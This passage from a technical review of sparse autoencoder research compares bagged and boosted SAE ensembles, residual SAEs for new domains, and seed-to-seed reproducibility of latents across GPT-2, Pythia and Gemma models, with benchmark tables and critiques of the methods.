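Even with some inflation, later rounds are more reproducible than one might expect. The first SAE differs between repeats, so the second has different training data as well as a different seed. If later latents only corrected errors specific to one SAE, few of them should recur.

### Interpretability scores

Gadgil and colleagues also scored the latents' interpretability automatically, much as Paulo and Belrose did.

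| Interpretability score | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE | 0.690 | 0.840 | 0.803 |
| Expanded SAE | 0.714 | 0.852 | 0.805 |
| Eight bagged | 0.738 | 0.857 | 0.799 |
| Eight boosted | 0.863 | 0.852 | 0.814 |

Bagging doesn't change the latents, so its expected score equals the base SAE's. The gaps between those two rows, up to 0.048 on GELU-1L, therefore roughly show how large the noise is. Boosting's gain on GELU-1L is much larger, but its gains of about 0.01 on the other two models are too small to mean much.

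Gadgil and colleagues conclude that a high total L0 doesn't make an ensemble's latents uninterpretable. The scores support this for individual latents, but they don't measure whether a person could make sense of a token on which about 2,700 latents are active, as on Gemma.

Later rounds also appear to learn narrower latents. On Pythia-160M, one latent in the first SAE responds to programming and technical terms in general, while one in the last SAE responds to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". But the comparison gives only one latent from each SAE, and not every pair fits this pattern. On GELU-1L, the first SAE's latent responds to the single word "where", while the last SAE's responds to technical terms and symbols in equations, which is arguably broader.

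Connectivity measurements give broader support. On Pythia-160M, where every SAE has 128 active latents, the share of latent pairs that ever fire together fell from 9% in the base SAE to 1.4% in the boosted ensemble. This drop is consistent with latents responding to fewer kinds of text, although latents that never fire would also lower the share.

### Missed features and corrections

A latent that fits an earlier SAE's error may represent a feature of the network that the SAE missed, or it may only correct the SAE's own mistake. Suppose the network has a feature f = (1, 0), and the first SAE has learned the slightly wrong direction d = (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.8, so they would count as a match. On a token whose activation is 5f, the closest the SAE can get is 4d:

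5f − 4d = (5, 0) − (3.2, 2.4) = (1.8, −2.4) = 3 × (0.6, −0.8)

A second SAE can learn the direction (0.6, −0.8) and make the reconstruction exact. The ensemble then uses two latents for one feature, only because the first latent was tilted. An explanation of the second latent could still score well, because that latent fires exactly when f is present.

The best evidence that errors also contain missed features comes from Engels, Smith and Tegmark's *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's error on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Such a map should recover much of the contribution of any directions the SAE simply missed. It predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15 to 72% across SAEs. As the SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, this linearly predictable part shrank while the rest stayed roughly constant in the middle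 layers, as one would expect if the predictable part held the features that wider SAEs learn.

Engels and colleagues then did something close to a second round of boosting. They split the error of a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 16,000 latents into its linear and nonlinear parts and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. Adding either part of the error back to the original SAE's reconstruction improved the model's next-token prediction roughly in proportion to the part's size.

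But a linear error isn't necessarily a missed feature. An SAE that made every latent value 10% too small would also leave a perfectly linear error. Engels and colleagues ruled this out as the main explanation because the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, while pure shrinkage would give 1. Their check doesn't rule out tilted directions, though, because the error in the example above is also linear in the activation and has a cosine of 0.6 with it.

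Comparing SAEs trained on different texts gives clearer evidence of missed features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2. The general SAEs left more linearly predictable error, so their error contained structure that a dictionary could have represented. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds theoretically that even an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the error if that feature varies widely while each latent is off.

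This, together with the recurrence of later latents across repeats, makes it unlikely that boosting learns only corrections. Recurrence can't rule out corrections, though, because different SAEs may tilt the same direction in the same way. A more direct test would check when the later latents fire. A latent for a missed feature should often fire without any particular earlier latent, while a correction should fire almost only alongside the latent it corrects.

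### Matching pursuit with one shared dictionary

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced matching-pursuit SAEs, which also work on remainders, but within the encoding of a single activation. They have no separate encoder. At each step, they find the decoder vector with the largest dot product with the current remainder, scale it by that dot product, add the result to the reconstruction, and subtract it from the remainder. They stop after k steps, and training minimises the final remainder.

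With the three axes as the dictionary, the activation (4, 2, 1) would become (0, 2, 1) after one step and (0, 0, 1) after two. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that each choice here depends on the previous ones, whereas TopK picks all its latents at once. Every step uses the same dictionary, and all its vectors train together. Boosting instead adds a new dictionary in each round, and each boosted SAE uses an ordinary encoder to choose many latents at a time.

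Matching pursuit also shows how fitting remainders can go wrong. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, which has 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, it gave the best reconstructions of the five SAE types tested but recovered the true directions poorly. They then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more variance but recovered the true directions less well. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit.

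Boosting might do the same, since its chain of encoders is also more flexible than a single layer. Running it on this benchmark would show how many latents from later rounds match a true direction.

### SAE Boost

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) use one extra round to extend an existing SAE to a new kind of text. They freeze the old SAE and train a small residual SAE to predict its error on that text. The residual SAE's encoder takes the original activation x, not the remainder, so the two SAEs can run in parallel before their outputs are added. In the earlier example, the residual SAE would take (4, 2, 1) and be trained to output (0.5, 2, 1).

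Koriagin and colleagues trained an SAE on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, using text from educational web pages. For each new domain, they added 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and trained the new latents on a billion tokens.

| | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, original SAE | 0.571 | 0.455 | 0.693 |
| Explained variance, with residual SAE | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.774 |
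| Next-token loss, original SAE | 0.935 | 4.716 | 2.464 |
| Next-token loss, with residual SAE | 0.767 | 2.060 | 2.279 |

The residual SAE changed explained variance on general text by less than 1% if it had trained for long enough. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce explained variance by up to 31%.

The large gain on Russian is good evidence of missed features, because the original SAE had trained mostly on English. Koriagin and colleagues also point out that the new latents have low cosines with the old ones, but this is weaker evidence of novelty, because a latent that only corrects an old one can also have a low cosine with it. In the tilted example, the two are perpendicular.

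The gain also does not depend on using the error as a target. When Koriagin and colleagues instead added 1,024 latents to the old SAE and trained only the new ones, explained variance was slightly higher on chemistry (0.726) and Russian (0.741), but L0 was also higher, at 56 against 52 on chemistry and 71 against 62 on Russian.

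## Ensembles tested on concept detection and bias removal

An ensemble that reconstructs activations better may not be more useful for finding a concept in a model or removing one. Gadgil and colleagues test both uses with tasks from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs.

They ran their main tests on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. They trained ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents each on its layer 4 residual stream, using 100 million tokens, and put eight in each ensemble. They then repeated the tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2-2B.

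### Finding a concept with one latent

The concept-detection test measures how well a single latent separates texts that have some property from texts that don't. For each text, Gadgil and colleagues average each latent's value over all tokens. They pick the latent whose average differs most between training texts with and without the property, fit a logistic regression classifier on that latent alone, and measure the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

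The four datasets are Amazon reviews (one star or five), GitHub code (which programming language), AG News (which topic) and European Parliament documents (which language). These are the accuracies on Pythia-70M, with 95% confidence intervals over five repeats:

| One latent, Pythia-70M | Base SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.618 ± 0.030 | 0.631 ± 0.036 | 0.624 ± 0.037 |
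| GitHub | 0.711 ± 0.020 | 0.715 ± 0.012 | 0.682 ± 0.021 |
| AG News | 0.733 ± 0.021 | 0.742 ± 0.037 | 0.759 ± 0.021 |
| Parliament | 0.938 ± 0.016 | 0.943 ± 0.016 | 0.920 ± 0.015 |

Bagging scores highest on three datasets and boosting on the fourth, but on each dataset all the intervals overlap or touch. Bagging's average gain over the base SAE is 0.8 percentage points.

The test is also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one fixed SAE on Gemma 2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. On the one-latent test, two single scores had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Averaging five runs would lower that threshold to roughly 0.016, but none of bagging's gains on Pythia-70M is that large.

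The gains are larger on the other two models, shown here with the expanded SAE as a further baseline:

| One latent | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Amazon | 0.663 ± 0.009 | 0.636 ± 0.007 | 0.702 ± 0.027 | 0.663 ± 0.013 |
| GitHub | 0.777 ± 0.032 | 0.740 ± 0.059 | 0.813 ± 0.002 | 0.762 ± 0.029 |
| AG News | 0.810 ± 0.009 | 0.826 ± 0.003 | 0.819 ± 0.012 | 0.798 ± 0.032 |
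| Parliament | 0.938 ± 0.012 | 0.942 ± 0.005 | 0.945 ± 0.002 | 0.939 ± 0.008 |
| **Gemma 2-2B** | | | | |
| Amazon | 0.797 ± 0.058 | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.883 ± 0.029 | 0.816 ± 0.053 |
| GitHub | 0.666 ± 0.023 | 0.676 ± 0.011 | 0.691 ± 0.005 | 0.692 ± 0.004 |
| AG News | 0.828 ± 0.027 | 0.811 ± 0.026 | 0.863 ± 0.009 | 0.828 ± 0.039 |
| Parliament | 0.835 ± 0.047 | 0.738 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.008 | 0.867 ± 0.003 |

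Bagging beats the expanded SAE on seven of these eight comparisons, and on four of them the intervals don't overlap. But the expanded SAE is a weak baseline here, since it scores below the much smaller base SAE on five of the eight. Bagging beats the base SAE on all eight, by an average of 2.3 points on Pythia-160M and 4.8 on Gemma, though the intervals don't overlap on only two tasks, both on Pythia-160M. Counting Pythia-70M, bagging improves on the base SAE on all twelve tasks, so the small gain is probably real.

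However, it has little to do with averaging, because bagging divides every latent's value by eight, which doesn't change which latent has the largest difference. The classifier therefore uses one ordinary latent from one of the eight SAEs and doesn't use the ensemble's reconstruction. Training eight SAEs separately and picking the best latent among them all would give the same result.

Boosting also offers eight times as many latents, yet it gains almost nothing on the two Pythia models. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that its later latents are too specific to match a broad concept. The selection rule may also contribute. Later SAEs reconstruct the small errors left by earlier ones, so their latents tend to have small values that differ little between texts. If the rule nearly always picked a latent from the first round, boosting would score about the same as the base SAE, and its score on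 Pythia-160M is roughly the same.

### More than one latent

The order changes when the classifier can use several latents. With five on Pythia-70M, bagging comes last on every dataset:

| Five latents, Pythia-70M | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.702 ± 0.015 | 0.703 ± 0.005 | 0.689 ± 0.015 | 0.708 ± 0.016 |
| GitHub | 0.805 ± 0.004 | 0.786 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.005 | 0.795 ± 0.016 |
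| AG News | 0.851 ± 0.005 | 0.862 ± 0.011 | 0.783 ± 0.023 | 0.863 ± 0.008 |
| Parliament | 0.981 ± 0.003 | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 0.952 ± 0.004 | 0.988 ± 0.000 |

Going from one latent to five adds 8.5 points on average for the base SAE and 9.2 for boosting, but only 3.0 for bagging, probably because the bagged latents include duplicates. If several runs learned the direction that best marks a concept, its copies also have the next-largest differences and fill most of the five places, so the classifier gets the same information several times.

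Boosting has a higher mean than the expanded SAE on all four datasets, by 0.001 to 0.009, but only the 0.002 lead on the Parliament documents lies outside the intervals. On GitHub code, one base SAE does best.

### Removing a gender cue

Spurious correlation removal tests whether a few latents contain all of a concept, so that deleting them removes it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned an earlier method that relied on human judgement into an automatic score.

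The data are short professional biographies from Bias in Bios, labelled by profession and gender. For one pair of professions, the training set contains only male professors and female nurses. A linear classifier trained to predict profession on this set can succeed by detecting gender, but it then makes mistakes on a balanced set that also has female professors and male nurses.

To correct it, the experimenter trains a second classifier that predicts gender and ranks each latent by its effect on that classifier. The effect is the dot product of the latent's decoder vector with the gender classifier's weights, multiplied by the difference in the latent's average value between the two genders. Gadgil and colleagues set the top 20 latents to zero and measure how well the profession classifier now does on balanced data:

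score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

Each A is an accuracy on the balanced set, and the oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 0 means the ablation did not change accuracy, 1 means it raised accuracy to the oracle's level, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy.

| Pythia-70M | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
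| Professor, nurse | 0.039 ± 0.008 | 0.047 ± 0.014 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.004 ± 0.006 | 0.006 ± 0.005 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.013 ± 0.011 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.027 ± 0.006 | 0.037 ± 0.009 | 0.014 ± 0.002 | 0.045 ± 0.014 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.017 ± 0.003 | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.003 ± 0.005 | 0.029 ± 0.003 |

Boosting scores highest on all four pairs, but its intervals overlap the expanded SAE's on every one. None of these SAEs removes much of the bias. If the biased classifier were right 70% of the time and the oracle 95%, boosting's best score of 0.066 would mean an improvement from 70% to about 71.7%.

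Bagging scores below the expanded SAE on all four pairs. Gadgil and colleagues think the bagged dictionary has more than 20 similar gender latents, so some survive the ablation. A direction that all eight runs learned accounts for eight of the 20 ablated latents, so the 20 may cover only two or three directions. The test therefore penalises bagging most for the directions that recur most reliably. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of distinct directions from each dictionary, which for bagging could mean up to 160 latents.

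The results on the larger models complicate this explanation:

| | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Professor, nurse | 0.626 ± 0.134 | 0.559 ± 0.102 | 0.700 ± 0.006 | 0.778 ± 0.038 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.485 ± 0.125 | 0.703 ± 0.085 | 0.770 ± 0.002 | 0.802 ± 0.053 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.543 ± 0.262 | 0.729 ± 0.080 | 0.709 ± 0.006 | 0.746 ± 0.108 |
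| Attorney, teacher | 0.318 ± 0.105 | 0.358 ± 0.046 | 0.414 ± 0.002 | 0.341 ± 0.029 |
| **Gemma 2-2B** | | | | |
| Professor, nurse | 0.406 ± 0.007 | 0.154 ± 0.127 | 0.415 ± 0.137 | 0.594 ± 0.037 |
| Architect, journalist | −0.391 ± 0.122 | −0.339 ± 0.177 | −0.259 ± 0.029 | −0.528 ± 0.160 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.206 ± 0.122 | 0.291 ± 0.106 | 0.121 ± 0.064 | 0.415 ± 0.177 |
| Attorney, teacher | −0.126 ± 0.141 | −0.252 ± 0.269 | −0.099 ± 0.061 | 0.237 ± 0.076 |

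On Pythia-160M, bagging beats the expanded SAE on three of the four pairs, even though about 61% of the bagged ensemble's latents have a near-duplicate. Perhaps two or three directions carry most of the gender signal in this model, so that 20 latents are enough to remove them, but nobody has checked this.

The scores on Pythia-160M are also more than ten times those on Pythia-70M. The type of SAE may explain part of the difference, because the Pythia-160M SAEs use TopK, which Karvonen and colleagues found does better on this task than ReLU with an L1 penalty.

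Boosting has a higher mean than the expanded SAE on ten of the twelve comparisons, but the intervals are separate on only three. On Gemma, boosting has the best score for three pairs and the worst for the pair of architects and journalists, where all four methods made the classifier less accurate.

The result for a single SAE can depend heavily on its seed. On Pythia-160M, the interval of ±0.262 for surgeons and psychologists implies a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 across runs, which is as large as most of the differences between methods.

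Another reason for caution is that the benchmark score may be a poor guide to an SAE's quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known directions and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those directions. With ten latents ablated, score and recovery had a rank correlation of 0.65, but a perfect SAE built from the true directions still scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 50 ablated, the correlation was −0.31. Gadgil and colleagues' main results fall between these settings, with 20 ablated. They report that boosting also stays ahead on Pythia-70M at other numbers of latents, but those comparisons rely on the same score.

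### Editing facts and separating classes

The appendix adds three more benchmarks. The first comes from *RAVEL* (2024), which measures whether an intervention can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. In the SAE version, the experimenter encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

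Targeted probe perturbation extends the ablation idea to several classes. The experimenter trains one classifier per class, removes the latents that matter most to one of them, and compares the drop in that classifier's accuracy with the drop in the others'. If removing the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by ten points and the other classifiers' accuracy by two, the gap is 0.08.

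The third is the cross-entropy score, the zero-to-one scale of next-token prediction already used to compare bagging with the expanded SAE.

| | RAVEL | Targeted probe perturbation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-70M** | | | |
| Base SAE | 0.3078 | 0.0164 | 0.9822 |
| Expanded SAE | 0.3077 | 0.0147 | 0.9845 |
| Eight bagged | 0.3078 | 0.0075 | 0.9949 |
| Eight boosted | 0.3080 | 0.0187 | 0.9974 |
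| **Pythia-160M** | | | |
| Base SAE | 0.4969 | 0.2635 | 0.9771 |
| Expanded SAE | 0.4970 | 0.2886 | 0.9783 |
| Eight bagged | 0.4977 | 0.0163 | 0.9829 |
| Eight boosted | 0.5020 | 0.2701 | 1.0000 |
| **Gemma 2-2B** | | | |
| Base SAE | 0.7355 | 0.0958 | 0.9780 |
| Expanded SAE | 0.7468 | 0.1377 | 0.9780 |
| Eight bagged | 0.7625 | 0.0162 | 0.9997 |
| Eight boosted | 0.7520 | 0.1168 | 1.0000 |

On the two Pythia models, the RAVEL scores hardly differ. On Gemma, bagging scores 0.027 higher than the base SAE and 0.016 higher than the expanded one. Gadgil and colleagues report narrow intervals for these scores, but they describe them as covering five evaluation runs, whereas the intervals in their earlier tables cover five experiment runs. If they evaluated the same trained SAEs five times, the intervals don't include variation between training seeds. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders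 as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.009 in the RAVEL score across five training seeds for a different SAE on the same layer of Gemma. Bagging's advantage over the base SAE is three times that, so it may well be real.

On targeted probe perturbation, bagging scores only a sixteenth as high as the base SAE on Pythia-160M and a sixth as high on Gemma. Duplicates are the obvious explanation, but they make it surprising that the same ensemble did well at removing the gender cue on Pythia-160M. The expanded SAE beats boosting on both larger models, by a clear margin on Gemma. Chanin advises against using this benchmark at all, because scores with 50 or more latents removed fell as SAEs trained longer, and scores with ten removed did not correlate with the recovery of true directions.

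Boosting's perfect cross-entropy scores follow from its very accurate reconstructions.

Gadgil and colleagues also measured feature absorption, but only on Gemma. Absorption occurs when a latent for a broad concept fails to fire on some examples because a narrower latent fires on them instead. For example, a latent for words that start with S might miss a few particular words. The absorption rate was 0.6% for the base SAE, 0.39% for bagging, 0.23% for the expanded SAE and 0.20% for boosting.

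### What the extra training buys

On one H100 GPU, a base SAE for Pythia-70M took 21 minutes to train. The expanded SAE took 3 hours 48 minutes, bagging 3 hours 56 minutes and boosting 5 hours 35 minutes. For this model, bagging took about as long as the expanded SAE but was worse at removing the gender cue and at detecting concepts with five latents. Boosting was slightly better than the expanded SAE at both, but took almost one and a half times as long. On Gemma, boosting took about twice as long as the expanded SAE.

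Gadgil and colleagues don't compare boosting with a single SAE trained for as long as the whole ensemble. Such a baseline could be an expanded SAE that spends the extra hours on more tokens, or a base SAE trained on eight times as many tokens. They also don't compare bagging with a dictionary in which the copies are merged, such as the pooled dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues build.

The comparison also lacks methods that don't use SAEs. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines were about as good as SAEs at identifying spurious correlations. *SAEBench* reports that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of its tasks.

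### Independent tests

No other group appears to have repeated the experiments with eight bagged or boosted SAEs. The nearest independent test is SAE Boost, in which Koriagin and colleagues add a single residual SAE to an existing one. On UN debates they compared it with other ways of adding 1,024 latents, training each on the same billion tokens:

| | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, UN debates | Explained variance, general text |
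|---|---|---|---|
| Residual SAE | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 |
| New random latents in the old SAE | 0.774 | 64 | 0.716 |
| Latents taken from a retrained copy | 0.703 | 57 | 0.719 |

The first two rows come closest to comparing boosting with a single SAE that has the same number of latents and the same training data. They tie on explained variance, but the residual SAE has three fewer active latents per token. Its advantage grew slightly when Koriagin and colleagues added latents for chemistry, Russian and UN debates together. On the debates, the residual SAE then had an explained variance of 0.770 and an L0 of 62, compared with 0.760 and 67 for adding new latents to the old SAE.

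These differences are much smaller than those Gadgil and colleagues found between boosting and the expanded SAE, which fits the suspicion that their expanded SAE was poorly trained. Koriagin and colleagues measured only reconstruction and next-token loss, so the evidence on concept detection and bias removal still comes from a single group.

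## Ninety-six runs on GPT-2: how often each latent comes back

Bagging and boosting don't compare latents across runs, so their results can't show whether recurring latents are the ones that matter. Finding out requires a reliable measure of how often each latent recurs, which takes more than a handful of runs. With Paulo and Belrose's nine seeds, each latent could be matched in only eight other runs. A latent with a 10% chance of a match in any one run would go unmatched in all eight 43% of the time, and would then look like one that never recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs.

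### The reappearance rate

All 96 SAEs are TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They were trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, where each activation has 768 entries. Each SAE was trained on a billion activations from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The activations came in the same order in every run, so the runs differ only in their starting weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues pick one SAE as the anchor and look for each of its latents in the other 95. The reappearance rate of latent i is

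p_i = (number of other SAEs with a decoder vector at cosine 0.7 or more to d_i) / 95

They call a latent unstable if it has a match in at most 5% of the 95 runs (four or fewer) and stable if it has a match in at least 95% (91 or more). With this many runs, the latent with a 10% chance of a match in each run would be classed as unstable only about 3% of the time.

The distribution of rates has two peaks, a tall one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. By these cut-offs, 52% of the latents are stable and 10% are unstable. The average rate is about 0.75, so about 75% of an SAE's latents should reappear in a single further run.

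Gerasimov and colleagues mostly compare the two ends of the range, leaving out the 38% of latents in between. These latents are spread thinly over a wide range, but together they outnumber the unstable ones almost four to one. Since the overall mean is 0.75, their average must be around 0.6 to 0.7. Of every 100 latents in one run, 25 don't reappear in a second. Roughly 13 to 16 of those belong to the middle group and about 10 to the unstable one, so the middle group accounts for at least half of the disagreement between two runs.

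### What separates stable from unstable latents

Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Since exactly 64 latents are active on each token, an average token has roughly 38 stable latents active, 3 unstable ones, and 23 or so from the middle group. Latents that fire with very high values are also more common among the stable ones.

Stable and unstable latents respond to different kinds of text. For each latent, Gerasimov and colleagues computed the entropy of the tokens on which it fires, which is zero if the latent fires on a single token and grows as its firings spread over more tokens. Both groups contain narrow (low-entropy) and broad (high-entropy) latents. Among the unstable latents, the narrow ones fire on punctuation and formatting, and the broader ones on short fragments of words. Among the stable latents, the narrow ones fire on a single word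 or a few close synonyms, and the broader ones on concepts that many words can express.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote an explanation for each latent. One unstable latent got "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", while a stable one got a description of the phrase "no longer" and related negations. Gerasimov and colleagues then counted keywords in the explanations that scored above 0.7 on a test of accuracy:

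| Reappearance rate | 0–5% | 5–10% | 90–95% | 95–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Number of explanations | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

Much of the change happens at reappearance rates close to zero. Latents that reappear in only 5 to 10% of runs have explanations that mention phrases five times as often as those of the unstable latents. This group has only 220 latents, so its larger percentages are uncertain by about five percentage points.

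Deleting every latent whose explanation mentions a substring would also be a poor way to filter out unstable latents. It would remove about 740 stable latents, which is 11.3% of that much larger group, and about 400 unstable ones. A narrow trigger is also not in itself a sign of error. GPT-2 reads rare words as sequences of fragments, so it may well represent fragments.

Stable latents also had better interpretability scores, on a test much like Paulo and Belrose's. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among them. The absolute scores are less informative because, by Gerasimov and colleagues' description, each test used 14 passages, only two of them random. The other 12 came from the latent's strongest activations or from sampling that favours active passages. If the latent fired in all 12, a model that always answered yes would score 0.86, so a cut-off of 0.7 is lenient.

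In another test, GPT-5 read 100 labelled explanations, half from each group, without being told what the labels meant. It then labelled 100 new ones and got 88% right. Based on the table, checking only for the word "substring" would get about 64% right, so the wording of the two groups differs by more than that one keyword.

### Masking latents

To measure how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues drew N stable latents at random, set their values to zero on every token, and decoded the remaining values as usual. They did the same with 4N unstable latents, because those fire less often. For each N, they averaged the results over ten random draws. They didn't rerun the encoder after zeroing the latents, so no others became active in their place.

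They measured the explained variance of the masked reconstruction and how much GPT-2's next-token loss rose when that reconstruction replaced the real activation. Even an SAE with nothing masked raises the loss somewhat, so the informative part is how quickly the loss rises as N grows.

Deleting latents also changes the length of the reconstructed vector, and that change alone might affect the later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore ran a second version that rescaled each masked reconstruction to its original length.

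Masking 4N unstable latents lowered explained variance only slightly, while masking N stable latents lowered it much more. Next-token loss followed the same pattern. There are only about 1,600 unstable latents, so N can't go above about 400, and the test removed under 5% of the stable latents but a large part of the unstable ones.

### Does the fourfold allowance control for frequency?

Stable latents fire about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so masking four unstable latents removes about 64% more firings than masking one stable latent (4 × 0.18 = 0.72, against 0.44). The stable latents still mattered more, so the difference in average firing rate can't explain the result.

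A latent's contribution also depends on how strongly it fires. If the rest of the error is orthogonal to a latent's direction, removing the latent where its value is z adds z² to the squared error. Suppose a stable latent fires once with value 4, and four unstable latents each fire once with value 1. The total activation removed is 4 in both cases, but the added error is 16 for the stable latent and 4 for the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues say they chose the fourfold ratio to approximately match "expected active mass", but even with an exact match, removing the stable group would add more error if its activation were concentrated in fewer, larger firings.

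A few extreme latents can also raise an average substantially. If 99 of 100 stable latents fired on 0.2% of tokens and one fired on 24.2%, their average would be 0.44%, the same as in the experiment. Yet the 99 would be about as rare as the typical unstable latent, and the other one would account for more than half of all the firings. Random draws from this group would do a lot of damage on average, but nearly all of it would come from draws that included the frequent latent.

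Lim and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously. In their GPT-2 SAEs, a randomly chosen stable latent fired more often than a randomly chosen unstable one only about half the time, as expected by chance. Their groups differ from those in the 96-run experiment because they used a neighbouring layer, judged stability from three seeds, and left out latents that rarely fire. Still, if typical stable and unstable latents fire at similar rates in the 96-run experiment too, a minority of very frequent stable latents would have to account for the gap between 0.44% and 0.18%.

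A stricter test would pair each unstable latent with a stable one that has nearly the same firing rate and average value, then mask the two sets. Gerasimov and colleagues already measured both quantities for every latent, so this would need no new training. Until someone runs this test, the masking result supports the claim that stable latents, taken together, carry most of what the SAE contributes to reconstruction and next-token prediction. It doesn't show that a stable latent matters more than an unstable one that fires equally often and equally strongly.

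### SAE type and sparsity

The 10% unstable share belongs to one type of SAE at one setting. On the same layer of GPT-2, with the same number of latents, other types gave quite different results:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
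| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so k is the average number of latents per token, and a difficult token can use more than an easy one. It behaves almost exactly like TopK. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several values of k.

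Within TopK, a larger k gives better reconstruction but less agreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents leaves fewer equally good ways to divide up an activation. Lim and colleagues found the same trend on Pythia-70M, where the share of stable latents fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128. It was only 3% at k = 256, but most latents almost never fired at that setting. Even among those still in use, only about 16% were stable.

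ReLU SAEs are by far the most reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose had also found, but they reconstruct worst. Comparing SAEs with equal explained variance makes it less clear that stability requires worse reconstruction. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and has a third as many unstable latents. HierarchicalTopK beats TopK with k = 32 on explained variance and on both stability measures. In both comparisons, the more stable SAE uses more active latents, so part of the tradeoff for stability is lower sparsity.

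Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss of a TopK SAE to give more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. This could lower the share of unstable latents, but explained variance fell substantially.

All the shares depend on the 0.7 cut-off for a match, since a higher cut-off makes matches harder to find. But at every cut-off that Gerasimov and colleagues tried, ReLU was the most stable type and JumpReLU was between ReLU and TopK.

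### Models, layers and dictionary sizes

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with TopK SAEs on three models. These are the shares for the smallest and largest dictionaries:

| | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
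| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% | 11.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% | 2.1% | 58.8% |
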